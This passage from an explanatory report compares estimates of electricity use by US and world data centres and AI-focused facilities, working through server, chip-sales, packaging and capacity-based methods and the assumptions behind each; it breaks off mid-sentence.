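An AI server here is rated at 10 kilowatts. It draws 7 kilowatts when active and 2 kilowatts when idle, and it is active 40% of the time, so its average power is 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2 = 4 kilowatts. An ordinary server averages 300 watts. Storage and network equipment together draw half a gigawatt, and the average PUE is 1.4.

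| Equipment | Installed | Average power of each | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 500,000 | 4 kW | 2.0 GW |
| Ordinary servers | 5,000,000 | 0.3 kW | 1.5 GW |
| Storage and network | | | 0.5 GW |
| All computing equipment | | | 4.0 GW |
| Whole data centres (× 1.4) | | | 5.6 GW |

Multiplying 5.6 GW by 8,760 hours gives 49.1 TWh a year.

If the AI servers are active only 20% of the time, their average power falls to 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2, or 3 kilowatts, and the country's total falls to 42.9 TWh. The next table shows the effect of this and other changes, made one at a time.

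| Change to the AI servers | Country's total | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 TWh | |
| Active 20% of the time, not 40% | 42.9 TWh | −12.5% |
| Service life of 4 years, not 5 | 44.2 TWh | −10% |
| Active power 80% of rating, not 70% | 51.5 TWh | +5% |
| Idle power 30% of rating, not 20% | 52.7 TWh | +7.5% |
| Full rated power all year | 85.8 TWh | +75% |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make because specification sheets list rated power. De Vries made the same assumption in the scenario for Google searches.

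### Which inputs matter most

Berkeley Lab's June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), tests the model in a similar way. The tests are for 2030, when the researchers expect AI servers to use more than half of all data centre electricity. Cutting shipments of accelerators by 15% lowered the total by 11%, and shortening their life from five years to four lowered it by 9%. The largest change was a 21% rise, which came from raising both idle power from 20% to 30% of the rating and the utilisation of inference servers from 20% to 30%.

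The active power figures come from measurements, but the utilisation figures come mostly from conversations with people in the industry. The 40% utilisation figure for inference servers in the 2024 edition was based on almost no measured data. Several experts later told Berkeley Lab that the true figure was probably much lower, because operators need enough servers for the busiest hours and many are lightly used the rest of the time. Smith and colleagues now use a much lower value, which rises to 20% in 2030, but they have no measurements to confirm it.

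Experts also disagree about idle power. Some suggested it could reach 50% of the rating in commercial AI data centres, where operators may keep servers in a more active state so that they respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chip maker supported the original 20%, but could not confirm how customers configure the servers.

The number of accelerators is also uncertain. Analysts often calculate it by dividing a manufacturer's revenue by an estimated average price per chip. Custom chips are especially hard to count, because companies such as Google, Meta and Amazon design them for their own use and rarely say how many they install. They made up 27% of the 7 million accelerators that IDC counted in 2024. IDC has only a worldwide figure for these chips and uses it as the US figure. Smith and colleagues do the same in their main estimate, but Google rents out its chips from data centres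 in Taiwan, the Netherlands and elsewhere, so the US total is too high by an unknown amount.

The update puts US data centre electricity use at 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total. Smith and colleagues report growth of 14% from 2023, which implies about 168 TWh that year rather than the 176 TWh estimated earlier. The estimate for 2023 fell mainly because IDC reduced its count of GPUs shipped and the researchers changed their assumptions about inference servers.

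In an earlier, larger revision, the 2024 edition reduced Berkeley Lab's 2016 estimate of the electricity US data centres used in 2014 from 70 TWh to about 60 TWh. One cause was that the 2016 researchers had taken figures from 2000 to 2007 for a small group of very powerful servers and assumed that their power would keep growing by 7% a year, reaching 20 kilowatts by 2020. The most powerful servers on sale today draw about 10 kilowatts.

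Both editions give ranges only for future years, so the two revisions, of about 5% and 14%, are a rough guide to how wrong a figure for a past year might be. The error could be larger, because a mistaken assumption shared by every edition would not show up as a revision.

### Why other US totals differ

Estimates of US data centre electricity use published since 2024 range from 176 TWh to 256 TWh, largely because they cover different years.

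| Estimate | Year | Electricity | Share of US total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, Shehabi and colleagues | 2023 | 176 TWh | 4.4% |
| IEA | 2024 | 183 TWh | about 4.5% |
| EPRI | 2024 | 177–192 TWh | 4–5% |
| Berkeley Lab, Smith and colleagues | 2024 | 192 TWh | 4.7% |
| Berkeley Lab, Smith and colleagues | 2025 | about 234 TWh | about 5.6% |
| International Data Center Authority | 2025 | 256 TWh | 6% |

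The figures for 2024 are within 9% of one another. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton compares the Berkeley Lab, IEA and EPRI estimates and concludes that their historical figures now broadly agree, which they did not in the past. But the IEA extended Berkeley Lab's method to the rest of the world, as Mytton notes, so its 183 TWh is not an independent check on Berkeley Lab's figure. Any flaw in the method probably affects both totals.

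The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, bases its estimate on data centre buildings instead of servers. For *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues), it collected data on the capacity of data centres in each state, including those under construction and those that developers had only announced. It found that data centres operating in 2024 had room for 35 to 44 GW of computing equipment.

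EPRI's 177 to 192 TWh, however, works out to an average draw of 20 to 22 GW, including cooling, so whole sites drew only about half the nominal capacity of their computing equipment. This is partly because, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), new data centres take several years to fill up and usually peak well below their stated maximum. Estimating electricity use from capacity therefore requires assuming a load factor, much as the shipment method requires assuming a utilisation rate.

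EPRI's agreement with Berkeley Lab is better evidence than the IEA's agreement because EPRI's starting point is so different. The agreement is not quite as close as it looks, though, because EPRI's range includes cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab leaves out, and would be lower without it. EPRI also calculates its shares as a percentage of electricity generated, not electricity consumed, according to Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*. This makes a share slightly smaller for the same number of terawatt-hours.

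The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, gives the highest total for US use, 256 TWh in 2025, as Storrow (2026) reported in *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*. Smith and colleagues estimate that use grew by 22%, from 192 TWh in 2024 to about 234 TWh in 2025, though their 2025 figure is partly a projection. The extra year therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between 192 TWh and 256 TWh. The other 22 TWh must come from a difference in definition or method, but Storrow does not describe how the think tank made its estimate.

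People also quote shares of 5% and 7% for 2025. Two sources can explain the 5%. EPRI's publications from 2026 put the share at 4% to 5% "today", but the underlying data are for 2024. The IEA's figures also give about 5% for 2025 if electricity use by US data centres grew by 17%, the rate that the IEA found for data centres worldwide. That growth would raise their use from 183 TWh to 214 TWh.

The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* attributes the 7% to the IEA, but this share is hard to reconcile with the IEA's other figures. US electricity demand was roughly 4,170 TWh in 2025, so 7% would be about 290 TWh. US data centres would have had to increase their use by almost 60% in one year, and they would account for 60% of the 485 TWh that the IEA gives for data centres worldwide. Unless a better source supports the 7%, a share of 5% to 6% is much more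 likely.

The US government's Energy Information Administration (EIA) has a different 7% figure, its estimate of the share of commercial-sector electricity that servers used in 2025. The commercial sector excludes homes and factories, and the estimate doesn't count electricity used for cooling, so the figure does not support the claim that data centres use 7% of the country's electricity.

### Where the numbers come from

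Reliance on shared data has long been a problem in this field. *Sources of data center energy estimates*, by Mytton and Ashtine, reviewed 258 estimates of data centre electricity use from 46 publications dated 2007 to 2021. Most covered the whole world, and 24 covered the United States. For a single year, the highest estimate of the world total was about ten times the lowest.

The reviewers then traced 676 links between the publications and their sources. They checked each source's type and whether a reader could still find it.

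| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Publications that cited IDC | 43% |
| Publications that cited Cisco, a maker of network equipment | 30% |
| Sources that were peer-reviewed | 31% |
| Sources that were reports without peer review | 38% |
| Sources with broken web links | 11% |
| Sources cited in too little detail to locate | 10% |

IDC sells its data, and researchers who buy it often cannot republish it. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the calculation from the beginning, even when the method is public. Berkeley Lab, for example, publishes its equations and most of its assumptions, but not the detailed shipment data.

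Estimates that looked independent were often connected. For example, a 2018 paper by Malmodin and Lundén drew on Berkeley Lab's 2016 report, which drew on a 2014 paper by Van Heddeghem and co-authors. All three also used IDC's data directly. An error in that data could have affected all three, and their agreement would still have looked like confirmation.

Assumptions spread in the same way. A 2013 paper by Corcoran and Andrae assumed that electricity use grows with internet traffic. Andrae and Edler adapted its scenarios in 2015, and the Shift Project, a French think tank, used their method in a 2019 report that many newspapers cited. By then other researchers had found that traffic could rise quickly without a matching rise in electricity use. At the telecoms company Telefónica, network traffic jumped during the coronavirus pandemic but energy use did not.

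Mytton and Ashtine did not judge which estimates were right, and they checked only the sources that each publication cited directly. Readers can no longer check a number whose source link is broken, but the number may still be correct. The review also ends in 2021, before most of the growth in AI. But estimates still depend on IDC, and the data have become harder to collect now that companies design more of their own chips.

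### Plans for an official survey

Meter readings can be used to test all of these models. Ireland's statistics office publishes a total based on such readings, and Mytton and Ashtine recommended this kind of data as a check on bottom-up estimates. The United States has no equivalent national count, but its government has begun preparing one.

In March 2026 the EIA launched three voluntary pilot studies, with online surveys in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies that run data centres in these areas and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one site. The pilots were due to finish by the end of September, according to the Institute for Energy Research, a US think tank.

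The agency's administrator, Tristan Abbey, told senators that a second round would cover at least three more states and that a compulsory national survey would follow. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) announced the plan in April, after Warren and Senator Josh Hawley asked for a compulsory survey.

The pilot results could not provide a national total because participation was voluntary and a company could report on just one of its sites. A compulsory survey could provide one if it covered enough of the industry. The pilots also collect data on servers and on-site power plants, whose output a utility's meter can miss. With electricity use and server counts for the same sites, researchers could calculate the average power of a server directly instead of assuming how often it is busy.

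## The world total for 2025 and how large it is

The IEA estimates from server shipments that the world's data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% from about 415 TWh in 2024. It says electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by about 50%, to 155 TWh.

These growth rates imply that AI-focused sites used a little over 100 TWh in 2024 and added about 50 TWh over the next year, nearly three-quarters of the total rise. Electricity use at all other data centres grew by only about 6%, from roughly 312 TWh to 330 TWh.

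The 2025 figure is an early estimate. When the IEA made it, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had not yet reported their electricity use for that year. Their reports will only partly improve the estimate, because the four companies used 110 TWh in 2024, or 27% of that year's total. The IEA mostly models the rest, and it describes data on the industry as patchy.

Dividing the two estimates by different world totals gives these shares:

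| | All data centres | AI-focused data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in 2025 | 485 TWh | 155 TWh |
| Share of electricity generated (31,800 TWh) | 1.5% | 0.49% |
| Share of electricity consumed (28,600 TWh) | 1.7% | 0.54% |
| Share of all energy (182,000 TWh) | 0.27% | 0.09% |

The last row uses the IEA's figure of 655 exajoules for world energy demand in 2025, from Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). One exajoule is about 278 TWh.

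The 0.09% is a low estimate of AI's share of all energy, because it compares electricity with fuel. Fossil fuels lose roughly two-thirds of their energy as heat when they burn, according to *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026). If fossil fuels had supplied all 155 TWh, power stations would have needed about 465 TWh of fuel, or 0.26% of the world's energy. AI-focused data centres also use wind, solar and hydroelectric power, which are counted by the electricity they produce, so the share is between 0.09% and 0.26%.

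### Three totals for the same year

Two other organisations publish world totals for 2025. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, puts the total at 447 TWh and forecasts 565 TWh for 2026. The Energy Institute, a professional body for people who work in energy, puts it at 788 TWh, using data from the research company S&P Global.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 387 TWh | 447 TWh | 15.5% |
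| IEA | 415 TWh | 485 TWh | 17% |
| Energy Institute and S&P Global | 658 TWh | 788 TWh | 20% |

The highest estimate of the 2025 total is 76% above the lowest, but the estimated growth rates are much closer together. An error that affects both years in the same proportion changes the total without changing the growth rate. We can therefore be more confident that data centres' electricity use grew by 15% to 20% than about any particular total in terawatt-hours.

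The Energy Institute's figure is 303 TWh higher than the IEA's, partly because only the Energy Institute includes cryptocurrency mining, in which computers compete to perform calculations in return for digital currency. Our World in Data estimates that mining uses 150 to 200 TWh a year, which it describes as almost two-thirds of the difference. That is true only at the top of the range, since 150 TWh is about half.

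| Step | Low mining estimate | High mining estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Institute total | 788 TWh | 788 TWh |
| Cryptocurrency mining | −150 TWh | −200 TWh |
| Total without mining | 638 TWh | 588 TWh |
| IEA total | −485 TWh | −485 TWh |
| Remaining gap | 153 TWh | 103 TWh |

The remaining gap is 103 to 153 TWh. The top of that range is about as large as the IEA's whole estimate for AI-focused data centres. Our World in Data attributes the gap to a difference in method. S&P Global starts with the capacity of data centres and assumes how much of it they use, whereas the IEA estimates the electricity used by the equipment inside.

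A modest difference in the assumed load factor could produce a gap of this size. The IEA's load factor of 48% for 2025 implies that the world's data centres would have used about 1,010 TWh if they had run at full capacity all year. With the same capacity, a load factor between 58% and 63% would give the Energy Institute's total without mining, 588 to 638 TWh. S&P Global may also count more capacity than the IEA does. Neither organisation publishes its method in enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

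The gap between the two series has also more than doubled since 2020, when the Energy Institute's total was 411 TWh and the IEA's was 270 TWh, a difference of 141 TWh. Growth in mining could explain this, but so could a load factor that is slightly too high, because the error in terawatt-hours grows as companies build more data centres.

### Where cooling goes

Gartner's total is 8% below the IEA's, but its figure for AI looks much lower. It puts AI servers at 95 TWh in 2025, or 21% of its total, compared with the IEA's 155 TWh, or 32%. Gartner's AI figure excludes cooling and other infrastructure, which it counts separately, while the IEA's covers whole AI-focused sites, including their cooling.

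| Gartner's category | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 52 TWh | 95 TWh | 175 TWh |
| Conventional servers | 191 TWh | 193 TWh | 195 TWh |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 144 TWh | 159 TWh | 195 TWh |
| Total | 387 TWh | 447 TWh | 565 TWh |

AI servers used 33% of all server electricity in 2025. If they also accounted for 33% of the electricity used by cooling and other infrastructure, their total would be about 147 TWh, close to the IEA's figure of 155 TWh.

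This agreement is partly luck. AI servers often run in new hyperscale buildings, where cooling takes much less electricity than in an old server room, so an equal share is probably too much. At the IEA's average PUE for hyperscale sites, 1.13, the 95 TWh would rise to only 107 TWh, though this leaves out storage and network equipment. The same equal split for 2024 gives AI 82 TWh, well below the IEA's figure of just over 100 TWh. Gartner's figures therefore imply that AI's electricity use grew by about 80% in 2025, compared with the IEA's 50%.

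The two sources agree more closely on the electricity used by all servers. Gartner's figure for AI and conventional servers combined is 288 TWh in 2025. The IEA says servers use an average of 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre. If that share applied to the IEA's total of 485 TWh, servers used 291 TWh. The difference between the two world totals would then come mainly from cooling, storage and networks.

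Gartner also estimates the world's data centre power demand at 104 GW in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) describes this as peak capacity. If so, 447 TWh implies a load factor of 49%, almost the same as the IEA's 48%.

### The United States and China

The estimates differ more for individual countries. *Data centers use more power in the US* (McCarthy, 2026), citing Energy Institute data, puts US data centre use at nearly 313 TWh in 2025. Berkeley Lab estimates about 234 TWh for the same year. Tom's Hardware reports that Gartner forecasts only 204 TWh for 2026, which is less than Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2025. Gartner and Berkeley Lab probably can't both be right unless they define a data centre differently.

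The claim that US data centres use 7% of the country's electricity, which The Deep Dive attributed to the IEA, probably also comes from the Energy Institute's data. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 28/2026* (2026), from a research institute at Finland's central bank, gives the same figure and takes it from the Energy Institute's review. But the 7% includes cryptocurrency mining, so 5% to 6% is still the better estimate for data centres alone.

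BOFIT attributes 26% of the Energy Institute's total to China (about 205 TWh) and 18% to Europe (about 142 TWh). China used more than 9,500 TWh of electricity in 2025, so its data centres accounted for roughly 2% of the country's use.

The estimate for China is probably the least reliable large part of any world total. The four companies whose electricity use the IEA reports separately are all American, and Berkeley Lab's detailed model covers only the United States. Much of the public information about China covers what companies have built or announced. For example, China registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs each in 2025, but this count does not measure their electricity use. Chinese officials, including the president, have warned against overinvestment in data centres, and developers have cancelled many projects. If a large part of the new capacity is idle, an estimate based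 on capacity could be much too high.

An error of 25% in the Chinese figure would change the world total of 788 TWh by about 50 TWh. That is only 6% of the total, but it is as much as the electricity use of AI-focused data centres worldwide grew in 2025.

### Large compared with what?

World electricity demand rose by around 800 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Data centres accounted for 70 TWh of that increase, or about 9%, which is nearly six times their share of all electricity generated.

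The IEA includes data centres in the buildings sector, which accounted for nearly 45% of the growth.

| Use | Added in 2025 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and smaller uses | about 350 TWh | about 44% |
| Buildings other than data centres | about 290 TWh | about 36% |
| Transport | over 80 TWh | over 10% |
| Data centres | about 70 TWh | about 9% |
| AI-focused data centres (part of the row above) | about 50 TWh | about 6% |

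Air conditioners, heat pumps, household appliances and ordinary shops and offices together added about four times as much electricity demand as data centres. Industry and smaller uses added about five times as much. According to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, data centres and electric vehicles both account for "relatively slim shares" of the growth, even though their use rose sharply.

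Data centres account for a larger share of the growth in the Energy Institute's figures. Their electricity use rose by 130 TWh while world generation rose by 940 TWh, which is about 14%. Evans and Nam put the share at 15%. Some of the 130 TWh may be cryptocurrency mining, so the share is best given as a range of 9% to 15%.

Data centres' share of the growth in electricity demand also depends on how much other uses grow, so cooler weather alone can raise it. World demand rose by 4.4%, or nearly 1,200 TWh, in 2024, partly because heatwaves increased the use of air conditioning. If data centres had added 70 TWh that year, they would have accounted for 6% of the increase. Demand grew more slowly in 2025, partly because an early monsoon in India reduced the need for cooling and for pumping water to farms. India's electricity use rose by only 1.4%, after four years of growth above 6%.

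Electric vehicles are another fast-growing new use of electricity. They account for about 1% of the world's electricity use in 2026, compared with 2% to 3% for data centres, according to S&P Global's *multidimensional energy future*. Electric vehicles' electricity use grew by 38% in 2025, more than twice as fast as that of data centres overall but more slowly than that of AI-focused data centres.

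But a terawatt-hour used by electric cars affects total energy use differently from one used by data centres. An electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol or diesel one, according to the think tank Ember in the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Charging it raises electricity demand but usually saves more energy in fuel than it uses. Data centres may also save energy elsewhere, for example when a video call replaces a flight, but there is no similarly fixed ratio between the electricity they use and the energy they save.

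### Comparisons with countries

Many reports compare data centres with countries. The 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 is about as much electricity as Germany generates in a year, according to Our World in Data. AI-focused data centres used about half as much as the United Kingdom, whose annual demand is a little over 310 TWh. These comparisons make the totals sound large, but they give the same information as the percentages, since Germany generates about 1.5% of the world's electricity.

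Comparisons with countries also depend on which estimate the writer chooses. McCarthy notes that US data centres used more electricity than Australia, Italy, Spain or the United Kingdom generated. This is true with the Energy Institute's estimate of 313 TWh, but Berkeley Lab's estimate of 234 TWh is about a quarter less than the United Kingdom's annual demand.

China's electricity demand rose by 5.1% in 2025, or about 460 TWh. That increase is nearly as much as all the world's data centres use in a year, and roughly three times as much as AI-focused ones use.

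The 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 comes to about 59 kWh for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. That is less than 1% of the European Union's annual electricity use per person, which is about 6,200 kWh including industry and offices. But data centres are unevenly distributed. According to the IEA, 60% of people live in countries that together have only 9% of the world's data centre capacity.

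### Why spending gives a different impression

AI looks much larger when measured by investment than by electricity use. The largest technology companies' capital expenditure exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and most of it went to data centres. Five of these companies now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production, according to the IEA.

An advanced AI data centre, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power station. A billion dollars therefore pays for only 20 to 25 MW, which would use about 84 to 105 GWh a year at a load factor of 48%. Estimating AI's electricity use from the size of its investments, as if it were an ordinary heavy industry, would give far too high a figure.

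A high electricity price may not discourage an AI company very much. At an illustrative price of $100 per megawatt-hour, 105 GWh would cost $10.5 million a year, about 1% of the billion dollars spent on the data centre. AI companies can therefore afford to pay more for a quick connection than a factory could, even though their share of world demand is small.

### The case that 1.5% is small

Data centres, and AI in particular, were a minor part of the world's energy use in 2025. Sources disagree on the total, but even the Energy Institute's figure of 788 TWh, which includes cryptocurrency mining, is only about 2.5% of electricity generated.

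Without the growth in data centres, world electricity demand would have risen by about 730 TWh instead of 800 TWh, or by 2.6% instead of 2.9%. If every AI-focused data centre had closed permanently at the end of 2025, and demand elsewhere had kept growing at the same pace, world consumption would have returned to its previous level in about ten weeks.

The IEA studied energy companies' share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found no sign that investors expected AI to lift the energy sector as a whole. AI's demand was too small to have that effect. The exceptions were makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, and some nuclear companies and energy start-ups. Their valuations had become more closely linked to AI, probably because they sell what new data centres need.

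Solar power generated 600 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, over eight times the increase in data centres' electricity use, and renewables and nuclear together covered the whole rise in world demand. The growth in data centres may still have caused emissions, because without it power stations could have burned less coal and gas.

If the data centres' extra 70 TWh had all come from a coal-heavy grid that emits 800 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it would have caused 56 million tonnes of emissions, which is a rough upper limit. That is about 0.15% of the world's energy emissions in 2025, which were more than 38 billion tonnes. But it is about 39% of that year's increase, which was only about 145 million tonnes.

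The 39% is a poor measure of importance. Emissions fell in China, India and the European Union, which offset most of the rises in other places, including the United States. The world increase was only the remainder. If China's emissions had fallen a little further, the same 56 million tonnes could have equalled the entire increase. The number of tonnes is a better guide to the effect on the climate than either percentage.

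### The case that growth matters more

The other reading is that almost any single use of electricity looks small compared with the world total. Germany's entire electricity system is small by this standard, and so are the world's electric vehicles. Treating everything below 2% as unimportant would mean dismissing most of the uses that energy planners study. On this view, data centres stand out because of how fast their demand is growing.

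If data centres' electricity use keeps growing at 17% a year, it will double in about four and a half years. World electricity demand, growing at 3% a year, would take more than 23 years to double. The electricity use of AI-focused data centres, growing at 50% a year, would double in about 21 months.

Forecasts for 2026 support part of this argument. Gartner expects data centres to use 118 TWh more in 2026 than in 2025, about twice the 60 TWh increase in its figures for the year before. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that world demand will rise by 3.6%, or about 1,030 TWh. If both are right, data centres' share of the growth will rise from 7.5% on Gartner's figures to about 11%, even though demand elsewhere will also grow faster in 2026.

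AI's small share of the world's electricity may not stay small, but one year's growth rate isn't enough to predict how large it will become, because it is hard to know how long such rates can last. If consumption by AI-focused data centres kept growing by 50% a year and total demand by 3%, their share would rise from 0.54% to 3.5% after five years and to 23% after ten. The five-year figure is high but conceivable, while the ten-year figure would require far more chips, power stations and money than anyone now plans to supply. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use by 2030, or about 25% growth a year.

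Growth in data centre demand also varies widely between countries. Data centres accounted for around half of the rise in US electricity demand in 2025, according to the IEA. US demand grew by 2%, or about 80 TWh, so data centres there added roughly 40 TWh. That is more than half of the world's 70 TWh increase in data centre demand, though the US uses only about 15% of the world's electricity. US demand had grown less than a third as fast over the previous decade, and utilities had little recent experience of building for rapid growth.

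The first reading is more accurate for the world's total electricity use in 2025. The second is more useful for deciding how many power stations and lines to build, because planners must supply next year's increase as well as this year's demand. But planners need to apply it to their own grid, since the figure of 9% of world growth averages places like the United States with places where data centres added almost nothing.

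Both readings count only the electricity that data centres use directly. AI could also change energy use by making economies grow faster or industries more efficient. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. It also estimates that known uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules a year by then, about 3% of the energy that final users consume, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. Either effect would be several times larger than AI's present share of the world's energy. Both estimates come from models of how companies might use AI, so they are much less certain than the electricity totals for 2025.

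## AI's own share, estimated from chips sold and from buildings identified

The IEA estimates AI's electricity use from server shipments. Other researchers start from the number of AI chips that manufacturers have sold, or try to identify the buildings that house them. Their figures for 2024 and 2025 range from 46 to 263 TWh a year. The range is wide partly because AI grew quickly between the two years, and partly because some figures are for the electricity the chips could draw and others for what they probably drew.

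### Counting the chips

Epoch AI estimates that it would take about 30 GW to run all the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. The calculation is

power = number of chips × rated power of each chip × 2.5

where the 2.5 allows for the rest of the server, networking, cooling and other overheads. A million chips rated at 1,000 watts each would need 1 GW themselves and 2.5 GW with everything around them. The chips alone account for 12 GW of the 30 GW.

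Manufacturers rarely publish how many chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI infers the numbers from company finances. Nvidia, the largest seller, earned $102.3 billion from AI computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. At an average price of $25,000, that would be about 4.1 million chips. In its actual calculation, Epoch AI divides each quarter's revenue among several chip models with different prices, using Nvidia's comments to investors and prices reported by analysts and journalists.

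Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave shipment figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Its higher Hopper count partly offsets its lower Blackwell count. At 700 watts for a Hopper chip and 1,000 watts for a Blackwell chip, Huang's figures come to 5.8 GW and the model's to about 5.6 GW.

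The numbers for other manufacturers are less certain. For Amazon, Epoch AI assumes that the about 1.3 million chips in two large data centres serving the AI company Anthropic are roughly half of all the chips of that model. For the Chinese company Huawei, outside estimates of production in 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

### From 30 GW to a year's electricity

The 30 GW for the chips and everything around them is a capacity. Epoch AI notes that it represents every chip running at once at full utilisation. Drawing 30 GW all year would use 263 TWh, 70% more than the IEA's 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2025, which is an average draw of 17.7 GW. Converting the capacity to consumption requires three adjustments.

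The 30 GW includes chips that manufacturers sold in December 2025, which could have used almost no electricity that year. The IEA found from satellite tracking that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, a rate of at least doubling each year. If the stock of all AI chips also doubled, growing steadily from 15 GW to 30 GW, it averaged 22.5 GW over the year.

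There is also a delay between buying a chip and switching it on, because the owner has to install it in a server, put the server in a building and connect the building to a power supply. The estimate by You and colleagues counts chips when manufacturers sell them and doesn't model this delay. With an illustrative delay of three months, the stock of chips in operation would have averaged about 19 GW.

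Working chips rarely draw their full rated power. Epoch AI estimates that major AI data centres draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

| Adjustment | Average power | Electricity in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold by the end of 2025, at full power | 30 GW | 263 TWh |
| Average stock during 2025 | 22.5 GW | 197 TWh |
| Three months between sale and use | 18.8 GW | 164 TWh |
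| Average draw of 70% of capacity | 13.1 GW | 115 TWh |

The adjustments lower the estimate to 115 TWh, well below the IEA's 155 TWh. With no delay and an average draw of 80%, the estimate would be 158 TWh; with a three-month delay and an average draw of 60%, it would be 99 TWh. The IEA's figure is therefore near the top of the range that the chip count supports. It may be higher partly because AI-focused data centres also contain ordinary servers and other equipment that an estimate based on AI chips does not fully cover.

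The multiplier of 2.5 is also uncertain. Epoch AI based it on a data centre full of one recent type of Nvidia server, and other buildings will have different overheads. A multiplier of 2.15 would reduce the 30 GW estimate to about 26 GW.

Comparisons with cities can also confuse capacity with consumption. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* says the chips alone, without servers or cooling, would draw over 10 GW, around twice New York City's average power consumption. But that figure is the chips' maximum draw, so it is fairer to compare it with the city's peak demand, which is slightly higher at 11 GW.

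### Counting chips by their packaging

Alex de Vries-Gao, who published the estimate of 3 Wh per chatbot query under the name Alex de Vries, counted chips differently. An advanced AI chip needs its processor and memory very close together. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC packages them side by side on a thin piece of silicon cut from a wafer 300 millimetres across. TSMC told investors in 2023 and 2024 that it could not meet demand for this packaging, so estimating how many wafers it could process also gives an estimate of how many AI chips the industry could make.

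De Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, started from analysts' estimates that TSMC could process 126,500 of these wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. Nvidia used about 158,000 of the wafers in 2024. After setting aside 43,000 for Blackwell chips, de Vries-Gao multiplied the remaining 115,000 by 29, the number of Hopper chips that fit on a wafer, to get 3.3 million. Similar calculations for 2023, for Blackwell and for Nvidia's competitor AMD gave a total rated power of 3.8 GW for the chips.

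Nvidia and AMD used only 57% of the packaging capacity over the two years. Most of the rest went to chips such as Google's TPUs, whose dimensions and power are not public. De Vries-Gao assumed that these chips draw as much power per wafer as Nvidia's and AMD's, which raises the total to 6.7 GW. De Vries-Gao then added the other server components, which raise the rated power by 79%, and applied a utilisation of 65% and a PUE of 1.2.

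| Step | Nvidia and AMD | All chips packaged by TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the chips | 3.8 GW | 6.7 GW |
| With the rest of the server | 6.8 GW | 12.0 GW |
| At 65% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2 | 5.3 GW | 9.4 GW |
| Electricity in a year | 46 TWh | 82 TWh |

De Vries-Gao estimates 46 to 82 TWh, but the lower figure leaves out Google and the other companies. If the assumption about their chips is roughly right, 82 TWh is the better estimate.

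Multiplying rated power by utilisation may overstate consumption. Under Berkeley Lab's assumptions about active and idle power, a server that is active 65% of the time averages about 53% of its rated power, which would lower the 82 TWh estimate to about 66 TWh.

The 82 TWh estimate covers only chips made in 2023 and 2024. TSMC planned to double its packaging capacity again in 2025, and de Vries-Gao calculated that AI systems could draw 23 GW by the end of that year. If their draw rose steadily from 9.4 GW to 23 GW, it averaged 16.2 GW, or 142 TWh over the year, just 8% below the IEA's 155 TWh.

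The agreement is encouraging because wafers and server shipments are such different starting points. But the 23 GW was a projection made in the first half of 2025, and a different utilisation rate could easily have changed the result by 10% or more. The assumption that packaging goes almost entirely to AI chips is better supported. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's capacity for this kind of packaging in 2025.

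### Identifying the buildings

Unlike chip sales, a list of buildings can show where the chips run, and therefore which grids supply them and how much carbon dioxide they cause. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) lists 9,946 data centres around the world, using public evidence such as company websites, government and utility records, and maps.

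Deciding which sites run AI was difficult. The researchers examined 2,280 records about 451 likely sites and found specific evidence of AI hardware, AI work or a purpose-built AI facility at 181 of them. They treated the other sites as unresolved, because AI might be absent or the operator might simply not have mentioned it.

They then trained a statistical model to find sites with features like those of the known AI data centres. These features included a large power supply, a lot of power in each rack of servers, and liquid cooling. They turned the model's patterns into simple threshold rules, and tested the rules on companies that they had kept out of the training data. The measure of success was enrichment:

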